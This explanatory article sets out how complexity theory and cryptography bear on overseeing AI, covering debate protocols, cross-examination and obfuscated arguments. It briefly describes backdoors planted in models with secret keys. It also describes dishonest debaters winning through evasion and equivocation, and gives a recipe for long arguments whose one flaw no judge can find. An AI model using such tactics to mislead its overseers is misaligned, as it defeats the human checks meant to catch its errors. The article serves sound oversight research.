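# What complexity theory and cryptography show about overseeing and interpreting AI systems

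## The ideas from complexity theory and cryptography that the results use

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and communication any program must use to solve a given problem. Cryptography uses hard problems to build ciphers and signatures that would take an attacker too long to break. In recent years theorists have applied both fields to two tasks in AI safety. Oversight means judging whether an AI system's output is correct and acceptable. Interpretability means working out, from the numbers inside a model, why it produces that output.

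The overseer, the person or weaker system judging the AI's work, usually cannot redo that work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model learning to write long legal contracts, where a lawyer would have to read a whole contract carefully to produce one training label. Theorists therefore represent the overseer as a verifier, a program that can run only briefly and ask a human only a few questions. They represent the AI system as a prover, which has far more computing power and is not trusted. This simplification leaves out much about people, such as fatigue and susceptibility to flattery, but it keeps the gap in resources. It also makes impossibility results meaningful, because if no fast program can carry out a check on every input, a team of people with ordinary computers presumably cannot either.

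### Solving, checking and reducing

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. Complexity theorists call such programs "efficient". For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, is about 10³⁰. The definition is coarse, since n⁵⁰ is polynomial too, but it is convenient because running two efficient programs one after the other is still efficient. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time programs can solve.

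The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, compare such a problem to a crossword, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Another example is to decide, from a list of which pairs among 100 people know each other, whether the 100 include 20 who are all strangers to one another. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible groups of 20, but if someone supplies the 20 names, called a certificate, a checker needs to look up only 190 pairs. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program M such that the answer for input x is "yes" exactly when M accepts the pair (x, u) for some certificate u whose length is polynomial in the length of x. The definition requires certificates only for "yes" answers, and nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would show in general that no such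 group of strangers exists.

A reduction translates one problem into another. Swapping the two kinds of pair in the list turns the question about strangers into one about acquaintances. Twenty mutual strangers in the old list are twenty mutual acquaintances in the new one, so any fast program for finding acquaintances can also find strangers if it is run on the swapped list. In general, a polynomial-time reduction from problem B to problem C is an efficiently computable function f such that x is a "yes" input for B exactly when f(x) is a "yes" input for C. B is then no harder than C, apart from the time the translation takes.

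A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. Around 1971 Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that satisfiability is NP-complete. This problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The proof uses the fact that each step of a computation reads and changes only a few bits, so a formula of moderate size can express "the checking program accepts". Any choice of values that satisfies this formula contains a valid certificate. Researchers have since found thousands of NP-complete problems, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

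Most researchers believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of an algebraic counterpart, the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. Even a correct proof of the conjecture would not automatically settle P versus NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. Proofs that no efficient program can do a certain task therefore nearly always start from an unproven assumption.

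PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can try every certificate in turn and reuse the same memory for each. It also includes problems such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts n moves. The tree of possible games is enormous, but a program can search it while storing only the line of play it is currently examining. Researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, but this too is unproven.

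### Hard on some inputs, hard on typical inputs

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare and peculiar. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which requires that every efficient program fail on most inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, not just in the worst case, because users draw their keys at random and a typical key must be hard to break. Finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, since half of all whole numbers are even. Cryptographers instead use products of two large random primes, which nobody knows how to factor efficiently on an ordinary computer. Whoever multiplied the primes also knows the factors. A code needs both typically hard instances and a way to generate them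 together with their solutions, and P ≠ NP alone is not known to guarantee either.

Another average-case assumption is that the planted clique problem is hard. Someone builds a network by flipping a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to join them, then secretly picks a moderately large group of points and joins all of its members to each other. The task is to find the group, or just to tell such a network from one without a planted group. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) relies on this assumption for one of its constructions. The distinction between worst-case and average-case hardness also matters for neural networks because a theorem about the worst case need not apply to a network produced by ordinary training, which nobody selected for being hard to analyse.

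### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a proof that the prover writes down once. In an interactive proof, the verifier may ask questions, and the prover answers them. Interaction adds power only when the verifier can toss coins and tolerate a small chance of error. If the verifier follows fixed rules, the prover can predict every question, so the transcript could serve as an ordinary certificate and the problem is in NP.

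Arora and Barak say a problem has an interactive proof if some polynomial-time verifier satisfies two conditions. Completeness requires that for every "yes" input, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that for every "no" input, no prover, whatever its power or strategy, makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. The exact thresholds do not matter, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict pushes both error probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

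The standard example comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. Four vertices in a row and a star with one centre and three tips both have three lines, yet no renaming matches them, since only the star has a vertex with three neighbours. For large graphs such telltale differences may be absent. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by stating the renaming. To show that they are not, it would seem to have to rule out all n! renamings, and nobody knows of a short certificate that works in general. With interaction the prover can manage it. Call the graphs G₁ and G₂. A round goes like this:

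1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₁ or G₂, shuffles the names of its vertices at random, and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The prover states which of the two graphs H came from.
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, shuffled copies of G₁ and G₂ look exactly alike, so H carries no information about the coin. The cheater's chances follow from a short calculation adapted from *Lecture 6* (de Castro, 2017). Suppose that a cheating prover answers "G₁" on a fraction q of all shuffled copies. It is right with probability q when H came from G₁ and 1 − q when H came from G₂, which averages to ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ whatever q is. The coins are independent, so the cheater passes all k rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ,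 which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

The verifier in this protocol shuffles vertex names and compares answers, both of which are quick, without ever working out whether the graphs are isomorphic. Extra computing power doesn't help a cheating prover, because H doesn't contain the information the prover would need. Arora and Barak compare this to testing a person who claims to be able to tell Coke from Pepsi by having them identify the cups correctly in fifty blind trials. The honest prover, unlike the verifier, may need a lot of computation, and the definition of an interactive proof sets no limit on how much.

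The protocol depends on keeping the coin secret. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that, by adding two messages, any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the verifier reveals all its coins as it tosses them.

Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the class of problems with interactive proofs, called IP, is the same as PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore use an interactive proof to check an untrusted prover's answer to any of these problems, including who wins the long board game above.

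### Oracles

An oracle answers any question of a given kind in one step, without showing how. Chen and colleagues use oracles to represent human judgment or an outside database such as the web. For example, the verifier can ask a person whether a contract clause is fair, but it has no program for judging fairness whose steps it could inspect.

A proof relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle. Shamir's proof does not relativise. According to the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already described an oracle in 1987 relative to which some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof. Shamir's argument avoids this obstacle because it works on the written-out steps of a computation, and an oracle has no steps to write out. Much of the theoretical interest in debate, in which two provers argue against each other before a verifier,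 comes from this limitation.

### Cryptographic tools

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test behaves noticeably differently on samples from the two. Goldreich and colleagues make this precise by requiring that the difference in the probability that the test outputs 1 shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. Statistical indistinguishability is stronger, since it allows the test unlimited time. Shuffled copies of two isomorphic graphs are statistically indistinguishable because their distributions are identical. The output of a program that stretches 128 random bits into a million random-looking ones may be only computationally indistinguishable from truly random bits. The program can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, so a test with unlimited time could list them all and recognise them, but an efficient test may have no way to do so.

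A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (a proof would imply P ≠ NP), but most of cryptography assumes they do.

A digital signature scheme gives a signer a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Even someone who has seen many valid signatures cannot efficiently forge one on a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues use this asymmetry between signing and checking to build backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that only the holder of a secret key can trigger.

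A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find a grid point very close to the origin, other than the origin itself. A related problem, Learning With Errors, is to recover secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 17, so that only remainders after division by 17 count. The combination 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26 leaves 9, but someone adds a small random error and publishes 10. School algebra would recover the secret from a handful of equations without errors, but nobody knows an efficient method when there are errors and hundreds of secret numbers. Cryptographers like such problems because typical instances are hard provided that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on Continuous Learning With Errors, a variant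 with real numbers that has the same kind of guarantee.

Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program's workings without changing the function it computes. It guarantees that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. For example, one program might evaluate (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. Obfuscation does not hide anything that can be learned from a program's inputs and outputs.

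### Learning from examples

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a formal account of when a program can learn a rule from data. The learner receives examples drawn at random from some distribution D and labeled by an unknown function f from a known class F. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of future examples from D. The class F is PAC learnable if one learner does this for every f in F and every D, using a number of examples that depends only on F, ε and δ. It is efficiently learnable if the learner also runs in polynomial time.

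One example is learning a threshold rule on a line, which labels a number 1 if it is at least t and 0 otherwise. The learner can use the smallest example labelled 1 as its estimate of t, and it then errs only on numbers between t and that estimate. This gap holds more than a fraction ε of the distribution only if all m examples missed a region of probability ε just above t, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε and δ both at 5%, 59 examples are enough.

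The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no threshold gives the smaller number a 1 and the larger a 0. A very large class can also have a small VC dimension. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) mentions the class of functions on n-bit strings that output 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others. This class has 2ⁿ members, but its VC dimension is also 1 because no member outputs 1 on two different strings.

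The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, have a polynomial VC dimension when their size is polynomial, so a polynomial number of examples is enough to determine a good approximation to any one of them. If one-way functions exist, however, no polynomial-time learner can find that approximation in general.

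## Debate between two AI systems and the class PSPACE

A single prover has no reason to point out the weak places in its own case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a second AI system to look for them. They set up a game between two debaters:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
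4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its chance of winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one path through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration, and they stop when neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's opening move is good but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

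The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical question about people and AI systems. Their proofs apply to an idealised version of the game.

### Why optimal debate decides exactly PSPACE

In the idealised game, a polynomial-time program H replaces the human judge. Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question q is "yes", and Bob argues that it is "no". Debate decides a problem if the debater arguing for the correct answer can always force a win.

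If neither debater speaks, H has to answer alone, which gives the class P. If Alice makes one statement, it can serve as a certificate, and the class is NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins when there is a statement x such that H accepts for every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981 on alternating Turing machines, a model of computation that alternates between "there is" and "for every" choices.

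Debate can decide only problems in PSPACE, for the same reason that the long board game is in PSPACE. A program can search the tree of possible debates one debate at a time, and at the end of each it runs H, which needs only polynomial memory. When it is Alice's turn, the program records a win for her if any of her possible statements leads to one, and when it is Bob's turn, it records a win for Alice only if all of his possible statements lead to one.

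The other half of the proof shows that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about the number of primes below some limit. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her claim, so she says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second part. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second part. She says that one is 12 or 13 and one is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the second part once more, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the number it replaced and that 15 is 3 × 5. A debate about the number of primes below 2ⁿ takes only n such rounds.

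The general proof divides up the running time of a program in the same way. Take any problem in PSPACE and a program that solves it with a polynomial amount of memory. A snapshot of the program records the contents of its memory and the instruction it will carry out next. If a snapshot fits into m bits, there are at most 2ᵐ different snapshots. The program can never return to an earlier snapshot, because it would then repeat itself forever, so it finishes within 2ᵐ steps. Let it clear its memory at the end and stay in a fixed "accept" or "reject" snapshot. The debate then goes like this:

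1. Alice claims that the program gets from its starting snapshot to "accept" in 2ᵐ steps.
2. She states the snapshot halfway through.
3. Bob chooses the first or the second half, and Alice has to defend the claim about that half.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the claim covers a single step of the program, which the judge checks.

If Alice's original claim is true, she states the real snapshots, and every claim she has to defend is true. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she states, because if both halves were true, the whole claim would be true. Bob chooses a false half each time, and Alice ends up defending a step that the program does not take. The halving takes m rounds. For a program with 1,000-bit snapshots, 1,000 rounds reduce a claim about a computation of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to a claim about a single step.

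### A formula played as a debate

Irving and colleagues' own proof is shorter, because it uses the known fact that every problem in PSPACE reduces to evaluating a quantified Boolean formula. Such a formula puts "there is" or "for every" in front of each true-or-false variable. An example with four variables is

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂: (x₁ or y₂) and (y₁ or x₂) and (not y₁ or not x₂).

Alice chooses the x's and Bob the y's, in the order they appear. Alice wants the part after the colon to be true. The last two brackets together require x₂ and y₁ to differ.

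Alice can always win. She sets x₁ to true, which satisfies the first bracket whatever Bob does later. Suppose Bob sets y₁ to true. Alice answers by setting x₂ to false, and Bob finishes by setting y₂ to false. The judge substitutes these four values, finds that each bracket contains a true term, and declares Alice the winner. The judge has checked only one of the 16 possible assignments, and would still check only one if there were 100 variables and about 10³⁰ assignments.

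If Alice instead chooses x₂ before Bob chooses y₁, the formula begins ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₁ ∀y₂. Bob can then set y₁ equal to x₂, which makes one of the last two brackets false, so the correct answer is now "no". But if he carelessly picks the opposite value, the game may end with the same four values as before, and the judge will wrongly declare Alice the winner. The judge checks only the final values, not the moves the debaters could have made instead, so the result settles the question only if both played well.

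The judge doesn't have to read the whole exchange. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem debate can decide, the debate can be set up so that the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Alice writes out the judge's computation as a Boolean circuit, with the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's gate and 3 more for its output and inputs.

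### Human judgment as an oracle

Since IP = PSPACE, a verifier can check the same problems with just one prover as it can with two debaters. Adding an opponent makes a difference when the verifier has to consult a person.

Shamir's protocol turns a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which give the right results when 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The prover then makes claims about sums of this polynomial's values, and the verifier tests them at random points, where a variable may equal 5 or 12. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier almost always catches a false claim. Now suppose the formula includes the condition "a lawyer considers this clause fair", where a string of 0s and 1s encodes the clause. The lawyer can judge any real clause, but a string containing a 5 doesn't encode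 one, so there is no judgment to put into the polynomial.

Fortnow and Sipser's oracle shows that no other single-prover method would work for every oracle either. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets both the debaters and the verifier consult an oracle. The debaters' access represents what AI systems have learned about how people judge, and each question from the verifier represents a judgment by a human rater.

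The debate proof, by contrast, relativises. In the game about a formula, the judge sets each variable to either true or false, so any question to the lawyer is about a real clause. In the argument about snapshots, the disputed step might be "the program asked the lawyer about clause 14 and received the answer yes", which the judge can check by asking the lawyer. The search that puts debate inside PSPACE can also ask the lawyer whenever the judge would.

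A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues from this that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativises. People can answer questions, but nobody can write a person out as a Boolean circuit, let alone extend that circuit to polynomials. The team calls this a heuristic. Someone might find a useful exception, and techniques that don't relativise may work well where software can do the checking instead of people.

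The same team says that relativising is necessary but not sufficient. Giving everyone the same oracle captures human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines' own intuition, such as a debater's sense that an argument is wrong when it cannot say where. Chen and colleagues, in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept that the older single-prover results do not carry over to oracles, but try to repair them instead of adding an opponent. They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth.

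### Cross-examination

An ordinary debate cannot handle an object too large to write down during the debate. Suppose a short program describes a list of conditions on 2¹⁰⁰ true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and Alice claims that some choice of values satisfies every condition. Bob can name a condition and ask for its three values. But Alice then knows which condition he chose, so she can make up three values that satisfy it, even if they contradict the values she would have given for another condition.

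Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called cross-examination in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics problems. In those experiments, dishonest debaters often exploited ambiguous terms, giving a word whichever meaning suited the point under attack. Cross-examination lets a debater question earlier copies of its opponent, which have not seen the later exchange and cannot communicate with one another. In the example, Bob asks three separate copies of Alice for one value each. No copy knows which condition Bob has in mind, so Alice can be consistent only by settling all 2¹⁰⁰ values in advance. If no choice of values satisfies every condition, her choice breaks at least one, and Bob can name it.

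According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, this change extends the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the exponential-sized version of NP, in which the certificate for a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains PSPACE, and researchers believe it is larger. The argument relativises, because the judge again only asks for particular values and checks one condition.

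Copying a program and withholding part of a conversation from the copy is easy, but it is less clear how the game affects training. Barnes and Christiano suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. Some later debate protocols have no counterarguments, and UK AISI lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

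### What the theorem assumes

The 2018 theorem sets no limit on the debaters' computing power. An honest Alice has to know the snapshot of a program after 2⁹⁹⁹ steps, and running the program that long may be her only way to find it. Irving and colleagues say that their results about complexity classes are "analogies only" and that they do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think it unlikely that any physical machine will solve even NP-hard problems in the worst case, and they expect an AI system's advantage over people to come mostly from what it has learned. Debaters with limited computing power may also meet false arguments whose flaw neither can find.

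The theorem also assumes optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that debate reaches only a smaller class if the judge must be able to verify the answer without assuming that the debaters played optimally. If an exchange convinces the judge regardless of how well the debaters played, the exchange is itself a certificate, so the problem is in NP.

Finally, the judge has to be right at the last step. In the debate about primes, a judge who thought that 15 was prime would have let Alice win. Alice chooses which half gets the extra prime at each split, so if she knows of one number in the range that the judge wrongly takes for a prime, she can always choose the half that contains it. Bob cannot stop her by always disputing the false half. So a judge who is wrong about only one number in a billion can still be misled by a debater who can find that number.

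Human judges also have systematic faults. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. They also note that a judge may lack the background to assess even a single step of an advanced mathematical proof. Their theorem implies that a good enough judge would suffice, but experiments are needed to determine whether people are good enough. They suggest possible remedies, such as training judges or taking a majority vote among several.

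### Finding the winning strategy

Even if honesty wins at optimal play, training still has to produce debaters that play optimally. It helps that an honest debater defending the correct answer has a single strategy that wins against every opponent. Li and colleagues consider training much easier with such a dominant strategy than with the weaker guarantee that each dishonest strategy has some counter-strategy tailored to it.

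In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether two players can learn an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing strategy alone, when the number N of possible statements is too large to list. For example, if any string of 1,000 bits is a possible statement, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. They measure learning by a player's regret after T rounds, which is the total payoff the player would have earned by playing the best single action every round, minus the payoff the player did earn. If both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, the record of their play approaches a form of equilibrium.

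The usual methods for keeping regret low go through all N actions in every round. Chen and colleagues instead assume an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. Earlier work had shown that an exact oracle is not enough, since an efficient player may still have regret of order √N. Here N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so that is 2⁵⁰⁰, which no feasible number of rounds would average out. Adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle picks a reply reduces regret over T rounds to order √(T ln N). For a million rounds this is about 26,000, or 0.026 per round, up to a constant factor.

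Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls a second kind of regret, which measures how much better a player could have done by replacing one particular action with another every time it used the first. In small experiments with language models, adding noise improved the debates in some settings. But the theory assumes an oracle that finds the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements in a single step, which removes much of the difficulty. It also assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct.

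Lechner and colleagues drop the assumption that the debaters' payoffs are fixed in advance. In their model, a Proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a Responder attacks it. Both have to learn from the verdicts what kind of judge they face, and they are never told the true answer. In one example, the Proposer has two possible arguments about a single yes-or-no question. The judge gives the correct answer if the Proposer uses the decisive argument, and otherwise repeats whatever the Responder says. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the Responder then agrees, the judge approves, and the Proposer never has a reason to change its answer.

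A Responder that minimises its worst-case number of losses may well agree with the Proposer. It loses every round, whatever it does, against a Proposer with the correct answer and the decisive argument, so all its strategies have the same worst case. The expected number of wrong answers is then at least T/4 in T rounds. If the Responder instead minimises its worst-case number of avoidable losses, it always disagrees, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5 however long the game lasts.

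That change of objective does not always work. In another example, opponents who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues constructed both examples to show how the objectives differ, so the examples do not show that debate training usually fails in this way.

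The result on unreliable judges is also a worst case, but it applies even when the debaters cooperate. For every number d, there is a family of judges with which the debaters need make no more than d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

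## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes an honest debater who can always tell which half of a false claim is wrong. In 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing how well people can do this, with humans as both debaters and judges.

### The human trials

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that call for careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters, who included researchers and paid contractors, knew more physics than the judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one by whatever means worked. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten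 minutes of reading.

In the first debates, the two sides exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and online crowdworkers picked the winner. The results were poor, and they were still unreliable with bright, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

The dishonest debaters often won by evasion. When an honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice froze unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The team therefore made each side list its claims, and each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes further tricks and the rules that countered them. Some debaters made a misleading case out of claims that were each true, so the rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Others used "the iceberg"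 to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus the air in another, which cross-examination exposed. A debater could also stall by returning to the same pointless question, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing what to discuss next. A debater who knows where the mistake is recovers those points by winning.

Debates also needed a rule for scoring probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Under logarithmic scoring, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points when it is false, so it loses points on average.

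One tactic still worked after all these changes. Barnes found an early example while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

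### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose such an argument has n steps that all look sound, but exactly one is false. A debater who can only guess finds the false step with probability 1/n. With 1,000 steps, the judge examines a sound step in 999 debates out of 1,000. Repeated halving, as in the debate about primes, doesn't help. It takes ten rounds to get from 1,024 steps to one, and a debater who has to guess which half contains the false step each time succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

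Now suppose that a 1,000-step argument is correct and a dishonest critic says it contains a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge again examines one step and finds it sound. If the judge initially thought the two situations equally likely, the probability that the argument is correct rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999), which is 50.03%. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody has shown a flaw will accept the flawed one 99.9% of the time, while rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting the correct one too. Checking 500 random steps would expose the single flaw half the time, but would require half the work that the debate was supposed to save.

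Random checking works much better if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are false. If 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, a random check of 44 steps finds at least one false step about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is robust in this way, or short enough for a random search to find a single flaw.

They also give a recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments. Let F be the false conclusion, and choose a statement A that neither debater can settle, such as "the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even". Then argue:

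1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So step 2 is false if the digit is even, and step 1 is false if it is odd. Exactly one step is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can then support each step in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which gives four steps, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and still only one of them is false.

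In the physics debates, the dishonest debater would choose a claim relevant to the question, because an argument about ice cubes that relied on the digits of π would convince nobody. The claim would probably be true if the dishonest answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to derive the dishonest answer easily.

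### The assumption that fails

A debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, illustrates where the PSPACE theorem stops applying. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. A fast test lets Bob prove that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. If he could always tell which range contained one, he could find it by halving the range about 1,024 times, which would solve a factoring problem of the kind that ciphers depend on.

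At least one of Alice's two claims must still be false, as in the theorem's proof. The proof fails only because it assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can work out which claim is false. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often exploit this in ordinary language, without cryptography.

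Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust debate only on problems in the class MA, not on all of PSPACE as they had hoped. MA is like NP, except that the program checking the certificate may use randomness and occasionally make errors. For such problems, the AI system could write out the whole argument for a program to check instead of debating.

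The evidence from the trials is informal. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. The team had written several such arguments and judged by eye that the method seemed to work in general. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring the number.

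In physics the difference is less obvious, because honest arguments are long too. Two of the team's honest arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half of each was written out. An expert may sense that an argument is needlessly complicated, but Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge cannot check an intuition built from many examples. Barnes told Filan that she might find such an argument suspicious in mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

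### Separating human judgment from machine judgment

Brown-Cohen and Irving made the problem precise in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) with two oracles. The human oracle represents human judgment, and the machine oracle represents what the debaters can tell at once from their training. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The machine oracle can answer every question that the human oracle can, and more. For example, a person might be able to judge one sentence of a contract, while the AI system can judge a whole chapter at once. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that a program can expand any answer from the machine oracle into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

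Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 human-judgeable steps. The full human-judgeable argument has a million steps. A two-level debate tries to avoid writing them all out:

1. Alice writes down the 1,000 machine-level steps.
2. Bob picks one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands it into 1,000 human-level steps.
4. Bob picks one of these, and the judge checks it.

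Alice writes only 2,000 steps, but the protocol fails unless Bob knows which one to pick in step 2. Alice can fill her list with answers to questions for which the machine oracle returns "I don't know". In the RSA example, she could divide the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and write "no factor here" beside each. One entry is false, but Bob can't tell which, so he would have to see all 1,000 expanded. That brings the total back to about a million steps.

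The debate fails because neither debater knows where the flaw is. The human oracle would answer correctly if Bob found the flawed step. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions her argument relies on. Bob could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can win a debate about it if she gets it wrong.

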